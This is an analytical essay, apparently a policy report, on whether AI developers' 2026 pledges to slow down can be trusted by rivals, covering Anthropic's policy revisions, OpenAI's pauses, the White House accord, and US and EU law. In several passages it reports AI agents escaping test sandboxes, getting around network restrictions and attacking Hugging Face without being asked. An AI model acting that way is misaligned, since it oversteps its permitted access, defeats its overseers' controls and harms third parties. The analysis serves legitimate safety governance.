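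In the policy, Anthropic argues that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. It acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen". The argument is plausible but needs more support than Anthropic gives it. In Gan's model, a lab that almost stops while its rivals continue still makes a catastrophe less likely. Concluding that a lone pause does harm requires assuming that the paused company's safety work would have reduced the danger by more than its racing increased it.

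Anthropic also describes its old policy as committing it to adequate safeguards whatever other developers did. That description overstates the change, because the old policy also allowed an exception, though a less prominent one. GovAI's brief had already listed Anthropic among the companies that might consider their competitors' risks when setting their own safeguards.

Critics worried more about what the change implied for other promises. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. Some of them conclude that no laboratory's safety commitments are worth anything, and many expect Anthropic to make some effort on safety, but not enough to interfere much with its business. In the same post, thezvi asks why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic would not.

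Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought a pause appropriate. In July it stopped showing unredacted risk reports to all staff with regular clearance. It now has to show them to at least 200 employees, while the others receive a version with minimal redactions. The change probably helps protect secrets in a growing company, but fewer people can now notice if a published report leaves out something important.

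### The first test of the new policy

In autumn 2026 Anthropic reached one of the thresholds that the rewrite concerned, for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress by automating research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that Anthropic told investors this on 10 November, in a filing for its stock-market launch. It based the judgement on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had published a safety report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2. It did not think this model had met the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain.

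Under the 2025 version of the policy, AI that dramatically accelerated AI development would have required safeguards, and Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy models without adequate ones. Under the 2026 version, Anthropic plans ambitious security research, detailed records of its AI development and more systematic tests of how its models behave, but it has not promised to stop if these measures prove insufficient. The two versions define the threshold differently, so nobody can be certain that the old rule would have applied in November. But less than nine months after withdrawing its promise to pause, Anthropic announced that it had met a threshold of the kind the promise was written for.

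Even the date when Anthropic crossed the threshold is in dispute. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but considered it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold by then. Zinner notes that, by METR's calculation, the figures in Anthropic's unredacted report implied that progress was 1.97 times as fast as before, just under the threshold of 2. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the company had not yet crossed it.

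With numbers this close, a competitor could hardly have proved a breach of a pledge tied to that threshold, even with all the confidential evidence. Anthropic also told investors that it had in the past failed to notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened, so it cannot promise rivals that it will always notice that it has crossed a threshold in time to stop.

### Which promises held

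Anthropic has a better record with promises to produce a particular document or result. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report on every future model that was clearly more capable, and it published one for the next such model, Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026. Its new policy requires general risk reports every three to six months, and it issued them in February and August. It also aimed to build, by 1 January 2027, an automated system that could find ways around its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that rewards outsiders for finding such flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this goal on 6 October 2026.

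Promises of this kind take effort, but a company can keep them without giving up a model or a lead. Anthropic describes its roadmap goals as public targets rather than hard commitments, and it judged for itself whether it had met the last one. Still, it named a date and a measure in advance, and rivals could see whether it announced a result.

A date and a measure do not always make a pledge reliable. The Seoul signatories that published nothing missed a deadline that anyone could check, and Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro came late. OpenAI's promise of computing power specified a number and a date, but outsiders couldn't see the quantity it referred to. Companies were most likely to keep a promise when it demanded little of them and outsiders could easily check. Even then, a company might miss a deadline if it expected little embarrassment.

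Developers have been much less reliable about promises to give up something valuable. They have seldom had to break these promises openly, because they worded them loosely enough to reinterpret or replaced them before they fell due. For a rival that has already slowed down, a properly announced withdrawal can do as much damage as a broken promise. Anthropic promises to publish each new version of its policy on or before the day it takes effect, so it need not give advance notice. A competitor that had postponed a training run because of the 2023 pledge could have had no warning before 24 February 2026 that the pledge would no longer apply.

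OpenAI's treatment of its model Astra is a partial exception. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) rated the model's hacking ability "Critical", the first time the company had given any model that rating, and the company's framework then required stronger safeguards. The new monitoring needed about 20% more computing power, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). But OpenAI was rewriting the framework that imposed these requirements, and it acted after its models had attacked other companies.

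Developers have sometimes shown more restraint than their rules required. Amodei's earlier delays of Claude and Mythos are examples. In late November 2026 Anthropic announced that it would delay its latest frontier model by six weeks to strengthen protections against unauthorised hacking. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), Amodei said he could extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January. Rivals may reasonably give him some credit for this, but they have less reason to expect the same next time, because the decision depended on his judgement and he has not promised to repeat it.

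## How rivals responded to the 2026 pledges to slow down

In the second half of 2026, the leaders of several frontier developers said that AI was advancing faster than the work of making it safe, and two of the companies slowed some of their training. A competitor that believed them could have slowed down too, but it would have risked falling behind if they did not mean it. By 6 December, competitors had praised the idea and copied parts of it, but none had publicly given up a model or a training run because another developer had done so.

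### The staff statement and OpenAI's first pause

In July, more than 1,200 employees of competing laboratories signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. The signatories said that competitive pressure prevented any laboratory from slowing down alone.

The statement was not a safety pledge, because employees can't commit their employers to anything, but it did show that many people inside the companies saw their situation much as a realist would. It may also have made later pledges slightly easier to believe. A manager who announced a slowdown and secretly carried on would have to deceive or silence colleagues who had signed a call for pacing, and on the idealist view such people are the most likely to expose a lie. But signing a statement with 1,200 others takes much less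 courage than contradicting one's chief executive.

OpenAI slowed down in August for reasons of its own. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed environment for testing models. The Chinese business outlet 第一财经 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, reported that OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. It also reported that some of this work had already resumed when OpenAI announced the pause, but that the company's largest planned run was still on hold. Altman said OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the delay would affect later ones.

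OpenAI had good reason to pause regardless of what its competitors did, because its models had attacked Hugging Face only weeks before. The pause was real restraint, but OpenAI was not relying on anyone else when it paused.

第一财经 reports that some readers wondered whether other laboratories would start citing safety to explain training runs that had gone badly, since outsiders can't easily tell a pause for safety from a failed run. OpenAI was under commercial pressure at the time. Its revenue had grown 18% between the first and second quarters, to $6.7 billion, but its operating loss had widened to $12.3 billion, and some shareholders were unhappy that it was not catching up with Anthropic.

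Knowing why OpenAI had stopped would help a competitor predict what it would do next. A company that paused for safety might pause again when it found another danger, but one that was hiding a technical failure would speed up as soon as it had fixed the problem. A competitor that only wanted to know whether it had a few weeks to spare could ignore the reason, because a failed run causes as long a delay as a cautious one.

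### Endorsements within nine hours

On 12 September Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he gives two reasons for his change of mind. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second is the attack on Hugging Face, in which a large group of AI agents pursued targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents could take control of computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

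He asked every frontier developer to act as if the incident had happened to it. The attack was public, so his competitors did not have to take his word that it had happened, which avoided part of the difficulty with warnings between rivals. They only had to agree with him about what it implied for their own models.

Of the three steps in Amodei's plan, Anthropic undertook only the first alone, and that step concerned embedded evaluators, not the speed of development. The second step, the agreement among developers in democratic countries, required the other companies to take part. Amodei added that some useful forms of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support. The third step was up to governments. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, and that coordination would provide that time without developers losing their commercial advantage.

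In September, Anthropic was offering to slow down if others did, but it had not yet said it would give up any time itself.

Musk, Altman and Hassabis all endorsed the essay within nine hours. No company can revise its training plans that quickly, and endorsing the essay didn't require them to. An executive who planned to race would have had almost as much reason to praise it as one who planned to slow down. If, for example, 90% of sincere executives and 80% of insincere ones would have endorsed the essay, a competitor that initially thought a given rival was 50% likely to be sincere should have raised that estimate to about 53%.

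Two of the three had already taken much the same position. Hassabis had said in January that he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would join it. The day before the essay appeared, Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that Altman had told an all-hands meeting that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with rival laboratories, though agreement could be hard to reach. Altman's statement to staff only raised a possibility, but it is slightly better evidence than his praise for Amodei, because the employees who heard it will notice if nothing happens.

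Idealists could object that statements that are easy to make are sometimes enough. If every developer would rather slow down together than race, each may only need to hear that the others share this preference. This works best when nobody gains by misleading the others. In Rousseau's hunt, a man who intends to chase the rabbit has little reason to persuade his companions to keep waiting for the stag. A developer that intends to race does gain if its rivals slow down, so they learn less from its encouragement.

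The public also learned in September that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had been holding talks. Private talks can be more useful than public praise because each company can ask the others about specific dates and training runs. But companies can talk without relying on each other's pledges, and an agreement among these three would still have left Meta and xAI free to race.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, dared the companies to slow down without waiting for the government, arguing that nothing stopped them if they really believed the pace was dangerous.

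His challenge was partly fair, because a company can always do something alone. But a developer may sincerely want everyone to slow down and still think it would be a mistake to go first. Its failure to go first shows that its trust in its rivals was below the threshold it needed to do so, but does not prove that it was insincere. Three chief executives had just publicly agreed with Amodei, and neither he nor they announced that they would delay a model on the strength of that agreement.

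### OpenAI's second pause

Two weeks after the essay, on 25 September, OpenAI announced that it had suspended training and evaluation of its newest generation of models, its second such pause in three months (北京商报, 2026, *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练*). Five days earlier, an AI agent had got around the network restrictions of its test environment. On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. The next day Altman said on television that "we are pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

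OpenAI came closer than any other rival to following Amodei's call, and even put the word "pacing" in the title of its announcement. But the essay wasn't the only thing that happened that month, so the timing alone doesn't show that OpenAI was responding to it.

OpenAI's August pause makes it unlikely that Amodei's essay caused the September one. In August, a month before the essay was published, OpenAI suspended training after an escape. It did the same after another escape in September. The essay may have affected how OpenAI described its September decision, and perhaps made it easier to defend to investors, but the company's earlier behaviour is enough to explain the decision itself. OpenAI adopted a competitor's vocabulary, but it did not need to trust that competitor in order to pause.

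OpenAI did not slow down in everything. At its annual developer conference, held on the day of Altman's interview, it presented a range of products meant to make AI more persistent and independent, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. A company can sell existing models more aggressively while it trains new ones more carefully. But a competitor watching the interview and the conference would have had trouble deciding which better represented OpenAI's plans.

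### The White House accord

The companies first responded jointly to the call for pacing in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump published on 29 September. "Super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI in general. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), published in the newsletter of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, which mainly supplies chips to the others. Microsoft and Amazon, which have their own frontier safety frameworks, did not sign.

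The one-page accord provides for "four layers of controls and auditing". Each company is to have "robust internal controls", an internal team that monitors safety, an "independent external auditor" to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. The parties also accept that it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time. The accord sets no deadlines and no penalties for companies that ignore it.

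None of the four layers requires a company to slow down, so a developer could satisfy all of them and still train its next model as fast as its chips allowed. Auditors might find dangers that persuade the board to delay a model, but the accord leaves that decision to the company. Amodei and his rivals had spent September discussing the speed of development, but they signed an agreement about supervision at the end of the month.

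Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no penalties, so the obligation is only moral, the kind realists trust least. A president can informally punish a company that embarrasses him, but Trump had promised the same day never to stifle the technology, and he described the competition with China as a race with no "second place". A company that broke the accord through carelessness might annoy him, but one that merely declined to slow down would be doing what he wanted.

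The signatories and the White House disagreed about what the accord had achieved. Basu reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. Outside experts also disagreed. Rugaber and colleagues quote the computer scientist Shri Narayanan, who thought the accord was meant to balance regulation with room for innovation. Another computer scientist, Robin Jia, was sceptical of relying so heavily on self-policing. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on the internet and society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race itself would reduce the risks.

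Signing was imitation in the sense used here. The companies all adopted similar procedures, some of which they already followed or had promised before. A company that hires an auditor spends some money and may learn about a weakness in its own controls, so it hasn't made a mistake even if its rival doesn't hire one.

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the six companies later agreed on deadlines for the accord with a government task force, and that the White House published them on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim to" hold a meeting of an independent board committee that will review compliance.

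These deadlines make it easier to tell whether the companies keep their word. Outsiders can easily check whether a company has hired an auditor or published a timetable, and developers have kept promises of that kind fairly well. The internal standards are harder to judge, and an aim to hold a meeting is weaker than a promise to hold one. As Stan points out, the commitments are still voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Even if all six companies meet every deadline, their rivals will know that each has an auditor, but not necessarily what the auditor found.

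### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Amodei wanted to use the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He said that no incident had prompted the decision.

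Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety work from the teams that handle pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models), according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reports that the company introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve later ones. The models it was already selling stayed available.

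Amodei presents the measures as first steps towards voluntarily following the rules he would like to see in law. Unlike the September offer, they did not depend on what competitors did, so they are the best test so far of whether a rival would respond to an actual sacrifice.

Anthropic could lose considerable ground to its rivals by pausing pretraining for six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, quotes Amodei calling the delay very substantial because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's nearest competitor were three months behind, six weeks would be about half of its lead. The loss would be smaller if better preparation made the pretraining run faster, or if Anthropic used the idle chips to improve its existing models.

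The 14-day wait would probably slow Anthropic's research less each time, but it would apply to every new model. If Anthropic started using a better model for research every three months, the wait would take up about 15% of each three-month period. Anthropic could still use the previous model during those two weeks, so it would lose only the new model's advantage over the old one. That advantage is small when models improve slowly, and grows if AI begins to speed up its own development, which is the situation Amodei is worried about.

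Readers of the LessWrong post disagreed about whether the delay meant anything. One, writing as Archimedes, suspected safety-washing, meaning an ordinary business decision presented as caution. Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one generation of models and needed its computers for the later stages of training. It would then have had a gap before the next pretraining run anyway, which it could have called a pause.

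The staff transfers are some evidence against this explanation. Reinforcement learning is one of the later stages of training, so if Anthropic were using the gap for those stages, its reinforcement learning specialists would be especially busy. Anthropic would then be unlikely to move many of them to other work, though most of the people it moved could have come from the pretraining team. Another reader, RogerDearnaley, also gave weight to the transfers and described the delay as only one of several costly actions the essay announced.

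Others thought Anthropic would be foolish to lie. Jacob Young expected an employee to expose a false pause, since Amodei had announced it so publicly. Afterimage thought Amodei would not waste his company's reputation on such a small advantage unless the race was within a few months of its end. This reasoning is reassuring about the present delay but not about later ones. Patell and Guest fear similar behaviour from governments, which may keep their word until breaking it becomes valuable enough.

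Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who follows Anthropic closely, is more sceptical of the company's strategy than of its delay. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argues that Anthropic induces other companies to race by trying to stay ahead, while the standards it encourages them to copy are far too low. He grants that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own detriment, but says that at other times it does not, and that circumstances may leave it no choice in ways outsiders do not see. A competitor should give the delay less weight the more it suspects that Anthropic had no choice.

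Competitors can also infer from the essay roughly how far Anthropic's restraint goes. Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", although he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. A rival can reasonably expect delays of some weeks from him but would be unwise to plan on a year.

### What Anthropic's competitors did next

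Gangwar asked on 1 December whether anyone else would slow down. By 6 December no competitor had announced a matching delay. Six days is too short to conclude that none will, because a company may need weeks to decide whether to postpone a training run and might not announce its decision. Still, Amodei's rivals took only nine hours in September to endorse an essay that required no immediate action from them.

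Anthropic had also left its rivals little time to respond. Pretraining had been due to start in November, so part of the delay had already passed by the time Amodei announced it. Some of the work suspended in OpenAI's August pause had also resumed before outsiders heard about it. A competitor that wants to rely on a pause has to know about it in advance. If it learns of one halfway through and needs three weeks to change its own plans, the first company may be training again before the competitor has stopped.

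Anthropic also did not say what it would do if nobody followed. A company can give its competitors a reason to delay by promising to extend its own delay if they match it and to resume early if they do not. Anthropic's competitors would benefit from its six-week delay whether or not they matched it, and realists would expect them to use the time to catch up.

Anthropic itself may have been responding to a competitor. RogerDearnaley observes that OpenAI had lost about as much time that autumn because of its safety problems. If so, Anthropic could wait six weeks and be no further behind OpenAI than it would have been in the summer. He also suggests that Chinese developers were finding it harder to train their models on the outputs of American ones, so Anthropic may have been less afraid that they would overtake it.

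This would fit the prediction by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that a firm may slow down when a competitor does, but it would not show that Anthropic trusted OpenAI's word. OpenAI announced its pauses after they began, and everybody knew about the incident that led to the first one, so Anthropic could have based its decision on time OpenAI had already lost. Amodei also did not give OpenAI's pauses as a reason for the delay.

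OpenAI published its own proposal on 30 November. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web, the limits would rise over time, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. Altman and Brockman offered perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a possible way to set the limits. They also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

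OpenAI's proposal came out on the same day as Anthropic's announcement, so it was probably not a response to the delay. It is another conditional pledge, which would bind OpenAI only after its competitors had agreed to the limits. In that respect it resembles Amodei's September plan more than his November one.

Unlike a common delay, a limit on capability would also stop the leading developer first. It would have to wait until it could justify going further, while the others could keep catching up. Companies some way behind would therefore give up little by agreeing, and the leader would give up much more. If OpenAI and Anthropic each think the other is slightly ahead, both might find such limits attractive. But if one of them is confident of its lead, its agreement would be far better evidence of sincerity than the other's.

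A third party could treat the two announcements as the beginning of a bargain. Anthropic had slowed down without asking for anything in return, while OpenAI had asked for an agreement but had not said it would slow down first. Competitors learned that both companies at least wanted others to believe they favoured restraint, but not whether either would wait for the other.

### Other reasons to slow down

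Developers had several reasons in 2026 to slow down, or to say they would, that had nothing to do with trusting each other. One was the prospect of regulation. By accepting auditors voluntarily, the signatories of the accord could hope to postpone a law that would impose stricter ones. This motive explains the accord better than it explains Amodei's November essay. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he asked for mandatory testing and for rules that would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. A company that merely wanted to avoid regulation would not have asked for that, but a company might if it expected the rules to resemble its own practices and to burden its competitors more.

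Public opinion probably mattered more to the accord. The White House meeting was meant to address Americans' fears about AI, and Rugaber and colleagues describe opposition from both parties to the data centres the companies were building across the country. Trump said the executives had agreed to give more support to local schools or reduce energy costs. In his television interview, Altman said OpenAI had to make confident safety claims "so that people don't have a bunch of anxiety". By "people" he presumably meant customers and voters, not Anthropic.

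A promise made to reassure the public can still be useful to a competitor if the public can see whether the company keeps it. Voters may notice if a data centre raises their electricity bills, but they will not notice if a developer starts a training run in December after leading others to expect it in January.

Companies also had to consider their own employees. Siddiqui links Altman's more cautious tone to resignations and warnings from former researchers that spread widely online. After 1,200 people at competing laboratories called for pacing, an executive who dismissed the idea would have risked losing some of them to a rival. This competition for staff is the race to the top that Amodei describes, and it may explain why so many executives adopted the same language within a few weeks. It gave them less reason to adopt the same training schedule, because most job candidates cannot see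 a company's schedule.

A shortage of computing power may have made restraint less expensive for OpenAI. Demand for its Astra model was so high in September that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan so that it could keep serving existing ones. A company in that position can make money with the chips freed by suspending a training run, so a pause costs it less than outsiders might suppose and is weaker evidence of its intentions.

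The stock offerings are harder to interpret. Altman said in September that OpenAI would delay its own offering until it could "make confident safety decisions". This may be a smaller sacrifice than it sounds, because Basu notes that the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. OpenAI was also growing more slowly than Anthropic, so it may have had financial as well as safety reasons to wait.

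Anthropic announced its delay 11 days after an offering that had raised $81 billion, so the announcement cannot have helped it sell those shares. The money also made a six-week delay easier to absorb. But Anthropic now had public shareholders, who might sue if it misled them about its training plans. That risk gives competitors a little more reason to believe that the delay was real, though they cannot infer from it what Anthropic will do in January.

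## How far law replaces trust, in America, Europe and China

The realist argument assumes that nobody can make a rival keep its word. That is only partly true of OpenAI and Anthropic, which both have their headquarters in San Francisco, answer to the same courts and sell to customers in Europe. If a regulator would punish one of them for skipping a promised test, the other could rely on the promise even if it distrusted the company that made it. But the law would have to cover that promise, the penalty would have to exceed the gain from cheating, and somebody would have to notice the breach and bring a case.

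### Laws that hold developers to their own frameworks

California acted first, with the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Its strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. These developers must each publish a framework for handling catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

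A large developer must also do what its framework describes. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, failing to do so carries a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The developer also may not misstate its compliance, although reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. Only the state's attorney general can sue for these penalties, according to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises bills. A competitor that slowed down because it trusted a rival's framework can complain to the attorney general but cannot itself enforce the framework.

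SB 53 also leaves developers free to change their frameworks. They have 30 days to publish a material change with a short reason, so a competitor might keep relying on a rule for a month after its rival had dropped it. The law had been in force for nearly eight weeks when Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, and it did not require Anthropic to keep it. Because the law punishes companies for breaking their own rules, it also gives them a reason to write less demanding ones.

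The penalties are small for companies of this size. In the second quarter of 2026, OpenAI took in $1 million about every 20 minutes. The California Legislature had considered a maximum of $10 million before reducing it in late amendments. Neither sum would do much to deter a company that expected to gain several months on its rivals, though the company might worry more about the publicity of losing such a case.

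The same amendments removed the requirement to publish risk assessments for models that a company uses only internally. The company instead sends summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential. Promises to slow down mostly concern training and internal use, so the state might learn of a breach that competitors never hear about.

In the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own precautions while giving government bodies the power to check them. They consider it a first step that will produce evidence for later policy, and they want California to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models.

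In 2026, this approach let an outsider spot a possible breach, because a missing document is easy to notice. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI might have broken the law by releasing new models without risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including one for loss of control, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. But the law did not cover the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. One reason may be another late amendment, which limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm.

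Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, had earlier proposed a broader bill that the governor vetoed, and he thinks settling for the narrower law was a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the attack it asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The request itself doesn't commit OpenAI to anything, but a stricter law, if passed, would bind the company whether or not its request was sincere.

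New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to "implement, publish, and adhere to" their frameworks, in the words of the law firm Davis Polk. The act was not yet in force in early December 2026, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives its starting date as 1 January 2027. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to enforce the law and write further rules, so New York could tighten its requirements without passing another law.

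Two law firms give different maximum penalties under New York's RAISE Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), which predates the final amendments, gives $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* gives $1 million per violation. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law.

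The European Union can impose much larger penalties. Its AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce any risks found, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

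A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to write a safety framework, follow it and show it to the Commission's AI Office. They also agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, by criteria they set themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

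Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show another way that it complies with the Act. Breaking a framework is therefore not automatically an offence, but a signatory that ignored its own framework would have trouble defending itself. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For OpenAI, 3% of a year's revenue at the second-quarter rate would be about $800 million. The Commission can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market, which could take away much of what the developer gained by rushing the model out.

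| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | European Union: AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force in early December 2026 | Yes | No, starts 1 January 2027 | Yes |
| Binds a developer to its own framework | Yes, but the developer can change it | Yes | Indirectly, if it signed the code |
| Main enforcer | Attorney general | Department of Financial Services | European Commission |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation; $3 million for repeats on one account | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

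None of these laws limits how fast a developer may improve its models. They help a competitor most when it has to rely on a rival's promises to test, document and report.

### What customers and investors can enforce

Older laws against deception cover some of the promises that AI laws leave out. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that misleads consumers, and it has often done so when companies broke their published privacy policies. It could in principle treat a false claim about safety testing the same way.

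Companies can also be sued over public statements made outside advertisements. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court allowed a case over Nike's statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories, including those in press releases and letters. Nike settled before trial. A safety framework resembles those statements because it describes how a company makes its product and may influence buyers.

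A competitor can itself sue for false advertising under the Lanham Act, a federal statute. But it has to show that a rival's false claims deceived customers and so reduced its sales or damaged its reputation. A developer that believed its rival's promise and postponed a training run would have trouble winning such a case, because the promise deceived the developer rather than customers.

Investors have stronger rights, and Anthropic's investors have had them since November 2026. People who bought shares in its stock offering can sue over a materially false statement in the registration documents without proving intent to deceive. For a later false statement, they would generally have to show that Anthropic made it knowingly or recklessly. OpenAI is still private, so only the general ban on securities fraud protects its investors.

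Investors have recovered large sums over false claims about safety. After an explosion at a Massey Energy coal mine killed 29 people in 2010, shareholders sued over the company's statements about its safety record, and the case settled for $265 million. Their claim depended on the fall in the share price once the truth came out. If an AI developer skipped its tests and suffered no accident, its shareholders might make money and so have no loss to sue over.

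Courts also tend to dismiss claims over vague assurances, such as a statement that safety is a company's highest priority. A company that openly withdraws a pledge has not deceived anyone who buys shares afterwards. Securities law therefore gives competitors more reason to trust what a listed company says it has done than what it says it intends to do. Anthropic's announcement could have been fraudulent if it had not postponed its pretraining run in November. But the company could decide next year never to postpone another run, as long as it avoided suggesting otherwise.

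### Why rivals cannot simply sign a contract

Developers could avoid many of these gaps by signing a contract to slow down, with penalties for cheating, but antitrust law makes this dangerous. The Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are most hostile to agreements that fix prices or limit output. Two companies that agree to delay better models are withholding something from customers, as two carmakers would be if they agreed to make fewer cars. They also could not count on a court to enforce a contract that broke the law.

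A good motive may not protect developers from antitrust liability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this justification for restricting competition. One of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks the decision arguably prevents agencies from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition. Others think antitrust law's usual case-by-case analysis, the rule of reason, already leaves room for genuine safety work.

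The risk became concrete on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a class action in which four consumers accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to improve their products more slowly. They seek triple damages and a court order against the alleged agreement. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports their claim that the slowdown could harm paying subscribers.

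The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' responses as acceptance. Their complaint describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and contains no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow waiver from antitrust law. Altman then said that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption, and a day later the company confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead anyway.

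The plaintiffs may lose, because companies can lawfully behave alike if each decides for itself, and executives who endorse an essay have not necessarily agreed to anything. But the lawsuit gives every developer a reason to be careful about what it promises in public.

A company that slows down alone and asks for nothing in return, as Anthropic did in November, runs little antitrust risk. Promising to slow down if competitors do is riskier, because it is much closer to offering them an agreement. That is unfortunate, because such promises are useful to companies that would all prefer restraint but are afraid to go first. Lawyers may also advise executives to keep these promises vague, which would make them harder for competitors to rely on.

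Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that some senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. According to the complaint, Congress had enacted no such exemption by the time of the lawsuit. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support another bill, meant to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate joint work on AI security. An exemption that covered only security work might let rivals share information about an escaped model but not let them agree to postpone the next model.

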